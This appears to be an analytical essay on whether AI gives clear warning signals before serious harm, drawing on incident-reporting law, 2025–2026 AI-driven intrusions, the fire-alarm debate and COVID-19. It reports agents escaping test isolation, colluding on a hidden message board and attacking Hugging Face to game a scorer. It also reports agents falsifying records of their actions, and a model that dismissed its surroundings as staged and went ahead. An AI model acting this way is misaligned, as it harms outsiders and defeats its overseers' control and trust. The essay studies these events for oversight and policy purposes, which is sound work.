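The assumptions are simple, and the polls were very loose because employees voted with emoji. The agreement slightly supports METR's estimate, but it can't replace the redacted evidence.

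### The delay between private and public knowledge

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

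The number two mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra summarises the threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. After reading METR's assessment, she thought Anthropic had probably already met it.

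The public sentence in August was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two, which outsiders learned about three months later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by nearly 80% in that period. Someone who relied on the public version lacked this evidence but was not reasoning badly.

Access can also expose bad reasoning. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how employees used the model gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. In a March review of a different report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found most of the evidence clearly represented. Company reports vary in quality, and a government that can read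 only the public versions will have trouble telling the stronger reports from the weaker ones.

### Must harm occur before anyone has to report?

Laws can require companies to report what they would not otherwise disclose. In public health, the International Health Regulations require countries to notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people, within 24 hours of national authorities assessing the event. Mengesha argues that mandatory deadlines like this one create common knowledge while the facts are still uncertain.

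AI laws also set reporting deadlines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires incident reporting as well, and OpenAI disclosed the July breach of Hugging Face to the European AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

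A short reporting deadline helps only with events that must be reported. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that most definitions in the EU and Californian laws require harm to have occurred. All four categories of serious incident in the EU Act require it, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) counts only if death, injury or property damage follows. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in the two laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm, the SB 53 provision on a model that deceives its developer to get round controls.

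Applied to disease, this would mean that a country did not have to report smallpox until a patient had died. Waiting for harm suits AI especially poorly because the company that sees the warning often cannot see the harm. If a model helped someone with a biological weapon, the developer might have a record of the conversation, while a hospital in another country saw the patients. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result.

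Earlier reporting would produce more false alarms, which Mengesha warns erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. But a duty to report is much less burdensome than a duty to act. The WHO tracks far more epidemic events than it declares to be emergencies, and nobody concludes from this that it should receive fewer reports. Regulators also need reports of incidents that led to no harm, so they can learn how often harmless systems behave alarmingly.

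A list of automatic triggers works best for known dangers. COVID-19 was not on the WHO's list because nobody had seen it before. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria, which include triggers that apply before harm occurs, on ten real and constructed incidents. Five qualified for an international response and two for a lower-level alert, including one in which an AI agent had acted against its developer's aims. The other three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Better rules would catch more, but some warnings will not fit any category legislators wrote in advance.

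### Harms that no single report reveals

Even complete reporting of serious incidents would miss harms that are very common but small in each case. According to Gomez and colleagues, the AI system Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of real people an hour. One image might rank as a moderate harm, and SB 53 has no provision for adding them up. EU rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause, so a series of small ones can trigger a report.

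Some harms have no definite start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them might have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the total alone what the product caused. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do when they compare fraud losses with a normal level. Epidemiologists used a similar method to estimate excess deaths from COVID-19.

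To produce figures that work like case counts, AI companies would have to count the same things. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations and found that its model might severely weaken a user's control over their own beliefs or actions in fewer than one in a thousand, though that share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI measured an overlapping but different category, and it counted users rather than conversations. Nobody can add these figures together the way a health ministry adds up cases from two hospitals.

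## What did the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 tell decision-makers?

Between November 2025 and September 2026, companies and governments disclosed a series of cases in which AI systems broke into real computers. These cases are the best test so far of the claim that there are few clear signals before AI causes serious harm. In the earlier cases, people told a model to attack someone, but in most of the later ones nobody meant the model to attack a real target.

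### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. It spent ten days mapping what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored spying operation that had targeted about thirty companies and government agencies and breached a few. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company estimated that its model did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic published the report on 13 November, two months after it first noticed the activity. The next day it corrected the report's description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

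The disclosure led to little beyond a hearing. Three Republican House chairmen asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum security company to testify on 17 December, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that members focused on Anthropic's findings. But the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) criticizes the fact that those findings shared the session with quantum and cloud computing, and says Washington had almost forgotten them by the new year.

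The next large case did more damage and got less attention. From December 2025, attackers used Claude and an OpenAI model to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security made the breaches public in late February 2026. The first reports, such as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), described about a month of activity and the theft of documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. By the time Gambit published a technical report in April, the attack was known to have hit nine agencies over two and a half months, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records*. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved.

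*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists other cases that passed almost unnoticed. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that its model Claude Mythos Preview had left its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. In May, the security company Dragos described an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. The attackers had shown no interest in the equipment that runs the water supply, but Claude identified it as a target and planned a way to reach it, though the attempt failed.

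These incidents were strong evidence of the risk of AI-assisted hacking but weaker evidence about loss of control, because in most of them people chose the targets and supervised the work. An official who read about the Mexican breaches and worried about criminals rather than runaway models was reading the evidence correctly. The April disclosure was more direct evidence about loss of control, but it involved no victim, and Anthropic didn't announce it separately.

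### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from an isolated test called ExploitGym, which consisted of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report and other accounts show what people knew and when.

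- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents asking for a missing file. Others found it, and the notes grew into an improvised message board.
- In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
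- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It did not know whose.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network.
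- On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had. That was how OpenAI realised it was looking at the same attack, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI's staff therefore had usable signals more than six weeks before the break-in. Some of them had an innocent explanation, since a hacking test is expected to produce odd network activity. Suppose there is a 5% chance that agents have escaped their limits, and that alerts about odd network activity occur in 60% of well-contained hacking tests and 90% of escapes. An alert then raises the estimate only to about 7%. But isolated agents should not be able to write to each other. If they do so in 2% of contained tests and 60% of escapes, seeing it happen raises the estimate from 5% to about 61%.

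These percentages are invented, but they show why the message board was the more important observation. On 27 June the responders saw both but treated the board as part of the test, which looks like an epistemic failure even without hindsight. In July, by contrast, the evidence had not reached the leaders who handled the outage and had the authority to act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that they did not know of the board or grasp its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

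Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-based detection with catching the intrusion. Few organisations have anything similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) warns that the same attack could have gone further against a less well-defended target. It might also have taken longer to discover, so the known cases may overrepresent victims who were good at detecting attacks.

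### An account that changed for five weeks

OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a "pre-release model" that had searched for the solutions to a test. A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also used accounts on four other services. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company faced pressure for a fuller explanation but would not yet say when it would give one. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that the agents had been working together.

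The largest revision came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report alongside a review by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. In that review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They also corrected the earlier account of the motive. The agents could already produce the answer to any task, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to beat.

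Anyone who formed a view in July, including the specialists, was therefore relying on an inaccurate account in which one or two models stole an answer sheet. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five mistaken beliefs she held when she began the investigation, including how many agents were involved and what their goals were. Her guesses were reasonable given what OpenAI had disclosed.

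### What other developers found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had broken into outside organisations. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), published by the Associated Press, Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August and Google disclosed three on 18 September. Google did so after The Wall Street Journal asked. In late September, OpenAI acknowledged unexpected activity on American government websites, and the Australian prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for health-spending statistics. He said the company had taken too long to reveal it.

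The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes sustained action by agents against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and agents using one model took 17 of them, according to AISI's statement in Cyber Daily. That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, IST reports, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

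| Case | When it happened | Who made it public | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | At least 2 months |
| Mexican agencies | From December 2025 | Gambit Security | 2 to 3 months from the start |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days, then 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April 2026 | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
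| UK test | Discovered 28 July 2026 | AISI | 1 week |
| Google's three cases | May 2026 | Google, after a newspaper asked | About 4 months |
| Australian portal | 18 June 2026 | The Australian government | 14 weeks |

The public learned of incidents fastest when the victim had good detection or a government body ran the test. Disclosure usually took months when only a company held the records. At the recent pace of progress, the length of the tasks that the best models could handle would have roughly doubled between the earliest Anthropic and Google cases and the time outsiders heard of them.

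Some of the disclosures included a denominator, which incident reports rarely do. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported ten out of 122, or about one in twelve. The two rates are not comparable because AISI gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's figure probably includes many runs in which the model had no way of reaching anyone. To learn how often models misbehave, regulators would need to know how often the models had the opportunity to do so.

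### Misaligned models or careless companies?

CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) treats the July breach as misalignment that had moved from the laboratory into the real world. OpenAI likewise sees it as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Critics see ordinary carelessness in the incident and a good deal of salesmanship in how OpenAI described it. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI either let its agents reach Hugging Face or built poor barriers, and that journalists and researchers then repeated the company's claims about how powerful its agents were. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says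 in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that someone had simply left open some of the other accounts the agents used.

The charge that OpenAI was using the incident to promote its models is only partly convincing. Hugging Face found the intrusion, disclosed it publicly and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models were responsible, so OpenAI did not stage it as a stunt. But OpenAI did choose how to describe it afterwards, and an expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* points out that AI companies want to show both that their models are extraordinarily capable and that they take the risks seriously. That is a good reason to discount the adjectives in OpenAI's account, but not the evidence in the logs.

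The charge of carelessness is much stronger. IST found that in all of the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. But poor barriers explain only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked someone. Both readings can be true, and several kinds of evidence can help us weigh them.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, and a few refused. These agents were not a fair sample of all those OpenAI had launched, since most had found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Still, the figure counts strongly against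 the idea that they had strayed into the attack without realising they were out of bounds.

Higgins appears to be wrong that the agents in these runs were coordinating as instructed, because OpenAI had meant to keep them apart and the reviewers found that the instructions allowed only one specific way of solving each task. His point about training is stronger. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate in other settings and believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of that. It had also unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report.

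A third kind of evidence comes from testing the same model in a different setup. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The critics can fairly say that OpenAI had an effective precaution and did not use it. But the result also means that the model's good behaviour depended heavily on that precaution, which worries people who favour the other reading.

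The two explanations are easier to tell apart in AISI's case than in the July breach. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a broken barrier cannot explain what they did. The evidence is still limited, because the filters were off, the task was to hack something, and AISI found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as describing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", at a severity the institute had not anticipated.

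The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are closer to one piece of evidence of poor isolation than to three, because the same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for all three companies and attributed Meta's case to a fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Anthropic had also told its models that they were in a simulation. In one run, the model wrote that its plan would be "not okay" on the real internet, then decided that the surroundings were staged and went ahead. In July Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its testing partner. By September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

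This evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the warning-shot reading, in which some advanced agents stuck on a hard task will knowingly cross limits and harm outsiders. It doesn't show that they have lasting aims of their own. IST concluded that the agents in these cases were trying to finish a task, or appear to have finished it, and not pursuing any broader goal.

### How far could the outside reviewers see?

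The review by Wijk and colleagues was more open than most. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, access to the message board and conversations with nine researchers, and the reviewers took no payment. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, though OpenAI had originally planned on two. Cotra writes that the team discovered only on the second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions, so a two-day review would have missed this. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

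OpenAI chose the dates for the review, and it and the reviewers agreed to leave out the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's own handling of events. The reviewers could therefore learn a lot about how the agents behaved but very little about how careless the company had been. Higgins objects to these limits, and he is right that the review can't settle the question of carelessness, which matters most to him. Two outside experts told Scientific American in July that the isolation and monitoring looked weak, though one, Saxe, acknowledged that he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

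The reviewers also could not run the main model, and OpenAI withheld some information about its training. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because there was so much text, even though agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR has since asked for something closer to an air-accident investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. They could then measure how often the same model still attacked outsiders when it had solvable tasks, a clearer prompt or no training in cooperation. Investigators would have enough cases to study, because METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major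 developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

### Which responses can be traced to the incidents?

A decision made after an incident may have other causes, so it helps to check whether the decision-makers gave the incident as a reason.

OpenAI tightened its security, citing the breach and, separately, the abilities of its coming Astra model. It also quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September, the day after it disclosed its agents' activity on government websites, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ortutay reports that the delay followed safety concerns from the company's researchers, and that OpenAI had to weigh the model's abilities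 against unauthorised behaviour. The delay was therefore caused by similar conduct in a newer model, not by the July breach itself.

Officials who wrote to OpenAI also made their reasons clear. On 3 August the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on the breach. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve all relevant data. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. According to The Next Web, the breach triggered pleas in Washington, Berlin and London to slow AI development. A July open letter also asked for the pace to be controlled, but AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* lists it separately from the breach.

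The connection with legislation is weaker. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach can't have inspired it, though CNAS uses the breach to argue for the kind of reporting the bill would require. Later proposals fit the events more closely. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face case fits that description well, but this doesn't show that it influenced the drafters. None of the major proposals had become law by early December.

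The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI, dates from 29 September, one day after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those measures would address some of the weaknesses the incidents exposed. The timing makes it plausible that the accord was connected to the incidents, but it is weak evidence, since governments usually negotiate such agreements for some time before anyone signs them.

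Polls are the hardest evidence to interpret. In September, 73% of Americans in a Quinnipiac survey were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. A single poll taken after the July breach cannot show how the breach changed opinion. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before it, and even then people might have been reacting to lost jobs or data centres.

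### The July breach on the five tests

The result depends less on the date than it did for COVID-19 and more on where the observer stood.

| Test | Inside OpenAI, late May to early July | Outside, before 16 July | Outside, after 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, to some staff | No, apart from earlier cases elsewhere | Largely for one week in July, much less for the months before |
| Early enough | Yes, by more than six weeks | No | Too late for Hugging Face, unknown for more serious cases |
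| Diagnostic | Weakly for the network alerts, strongly for the message board | Strongly for AI-assisted hacking, weakly for loss of control | Strongly for agents that knowingly cross limits, disputed for loss of control |
| Has precedents | Yes, in smaller cases of cheating | Partly | Yes, with dozens of documented incidents |
| Commonly recognised | No, even among those responsible for incidents | No | Largely that it happened, not what it meant |

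OpenAI alone had several signals before the breach, and Anthropic's records had contained some since April, so the incidents don't support the view that AI gives few signals. Most of these signals stayed inside the companies, where nobody recognised them in time.

It is unclear how much warning these incidents give of something worse. Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company by early 2027, within about six months of the August report. The July agents directed their deception at an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She is not sure that a later group would leave such a clear record.

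## Does a clear signal lead to action?

A missing signal matters only if people would have acted on it. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of acting in time without a clear warning. If a clear warning would raise that chance to 90%, its absence matters a great deal. But if the warning would raise the chance only to 30%, better measurement of AI would achieve little by itself. Nobody can measure these chances directly, so people debating the question have relied on a psychology experiment, the record of COVID-19 and models of how people and companies respond to risk.

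### Smoke in a room full of calm people

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room.

- Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time.
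- When three ordinary participants sat together, only three groups out of eight reported it, even though the smoke grew thick enough to make people cough.
- Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time.

If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in only 38% of groups, so being with others made people much less likely to act.

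The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is worried but tries to look calm, sees that the other two look calm, and concludes that nobody else is worried. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, notes that Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different account, in which people fail to see the smoke as dangerous when those around them seem relaxed. On that account the students reason badly, because the calm of people who are all watching each other is very weak evidence of safety. If they instead stay only out of embarrassment, they may have judged the danger correctly.

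Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by removing the embarrassment of reacting to a possible fire. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expects the signs of AGI to remain open to dispute, like the smoke. Even people working on a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People can also explain away each advance in AI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the win was partly a sign of progress, but it also suggested that chess required less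 general intelligence than many had supposed.

### Do people obey real alarms?

Grace replied that fire alarms are not very effective even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals.

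This evidence is anecdotal, and Grace is not sure how well supported the explanation of the Woolworths deaths is. But the evidence still casts doubt on the idea that an alarm reliably creates common knowledge. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be certain that everybody else will consider it normal to leave.

Grace suggests that an alarm may at least give cautious people evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. Someone who looks for a fire because a bell rang seems more reasonable than someone who looks because they think they smell smoke. The thresholds that AI companies publish in their safety policies could likewise protect a worried employee from seeming unreasonable.

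She also doubts that people are waiting for an alarm. She thinks concern about a danger usually grows as evidence accumulates, people argue about it, and a few speak up early despite the embarrassment. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process may not be good enough for AI.

Public opinion has since developed roughly as Grace described. By late 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, although no single event had settled the argument. But people can worry without acting, and Yudkowsky's doubts about whether they would act together in time are harder to dismiss.

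### Two months for a virus, years for AI

COVID-19 tested how real institutions respond to warnings. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna argued that most governments wasted the experience, warnings and time they had. She noticed that people who dismissed the virus looked prudent while those who wanted early action looked panicky, and she expected the same with AI. In the discussion that followed, she wrote that if every home had a capable robot, some people would start to worry about general AI, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

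Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to the pandemic was poor but thought that AI differed in three ways. The pandemic brought new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas he expected the causes of misalignment to change little as AI systems became more powerful. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if there were several years to respond to AI. AI developers could also learn from failures in weak systems and avoid building dangerous ones, while governments cannot stop new viruses from appearing.

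Shah's point about new problems drew the most objections. Another commenter asked which unknown facts had prevented governments from preparing, given that some countries with the same information had done well. Krakovna added that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have predicted a shortage of protective equipment. Shah replied that countries usually fix a mask shortage by buying masks from a country without the epidemic, which fails when the epidemic is everywhere. He conceded that governments had also failed at familiar problems, so novelty could not excuse the overall result, but he kept his other two arguments.

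The argument about prevention has held up fairly well, because developers have found and studied many failures in tests. However, it depends on developers not building a dangerous system before they understand those failures. Krakovna also pointed out that governments can make pandemics less likely, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety. Prevention in AI is therefore better compared with what governments did about pandemics before 2020, which was too little.

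The argument about time is more doubtful. In March 2020 governments could close schools and borders under powers they already had. Shah himself warned that AI might not produce a crisis that speeds up decisions in this way. More than four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no major US federal proposal to regulate advanced AI had become law. Several years would be enough to pass legislation, but nobody can promise that much time at the current pace of AI progress.

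In a later comment, Krakovna judged that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. They also repeated some mistakes. The UK delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, and the UK and Canada imposed travel bans for Omicron when it was already spreading locally. She concluded that institutions can get better at acting on warnings that resemble earlier ones, which is encouraging if AI failures come as a series of similar, survivable incidents.

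### What happened to risky pathogen research?

In a 2022 post on warning shots, Soares proposed a more specific test, which was whether governments could ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19. This research gives viruses and other pathogens new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or cause worse disease, and some people suspect that it led to the pandemic. He thought it should be easy to stop because few researchers do it, the public often pays for it and no large industry depends on it. If governments could not ban it after a pandemic that killed millions, he saw little hope that they would restrain AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the danger is more abstract.

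His description was accurate in 2022, but American policy has changed a great deal since.

- In May 2024 the White House expanded the set of experiments that need special review. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan.
- In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, this halted 40 projects.
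- In July 2026 the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or the revival of an extinct one.

Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that agencies planned to implement the policy in mid-November.

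The change is still well short of the global ban that Soares had in mind. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop the research at every American institution, including those that use private money. The policy encourages other countries to stop but cannot make them. In August 2025 the supplement to If Anyone Builds It found little or no global coordination.

The new rules may also restrict the wrong work. Huxiu reports that about half of the suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, that shutting down the research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he says the policy could turn out to be anything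 from too permissive to too restrictive.

The strong version of Soares's claim, that the warning had no effect, is no longer true of the United States. Two presidents from different parties tightened the rules, which makes it harder to attribute the change to one election. The weaker version, that the response came too late to be much use as a precedent for AI, still looks right. More than five years passed between the WHO's emergency declaration and the order to suspend funding. If the recent trend continued for that long, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would double about 17 times.

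COVID-19 was also an ambiguous warning about laboratories, because nobody has established where the virus came from. It showed clearly that a pandemic can kill millions, but not that an experiment had caused one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to prompt action, given how little the research had achieved. That is a reasonable judgement about policy, but the slow response to a disputed signal is weaker evidence than it first appears about how governments respond to clear ones.

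### Cases in which governments did act

Readers of Soares's post offered counterexamples. Governments and companies repaired their computers before the year 2000, the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons and materials after the Soviet Union collapsed, and astronomers now track asteroids that might hit the Earth. In two of these cases people acted before any disaster. One commenter suggested that governments are more likely to act when the danger threatens decision-makers personally, has a clear date and has a ready-made response. Loss of control of AI has no clear date, unlike the year 2000 problem.

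Limits on nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to limits on AI. Yudkowsky has accepted that they worked partly because few countries could mine uranium or build centrifuges, and because the great powers did not want more countries to have the bomb. Advanced AI chips have a similarly narrow supply chain, which governments could use to enforce limits. But a more powerful AI system usually earns its owner more money, unlike a more powerful bomb. Developers can also make AI more capable through better software alone, and nobody knows how capable it can get before it becomes uncontrollable.

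These successes show that governments sometimes act well, but people chose them because they were successes, just as Soares chose a failure. We can't tell from these examples how often a clear warning leads to a good response.

A strong response can also be aimed at the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Iraq, whose government the United States overthrew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though it had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The same could happen after an AI disaster, for better or worse, since the people with a plan ready would have the most influence over what governments did next.

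### How a near miss can encourage risk

An event that reveals a danger without doing much harm may even make people bolder. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. Participants rated the manager of a space mission about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although the stated odds of damage had not changed.

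The odds were the same, so the participants who took more risk drew a conclusion the evidence did not support. Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that people's response depends on how they interpret the event. People tend to take more risk after an event they see as a disaster that did not happen, and more care after one they see as a disaster that almost happened.

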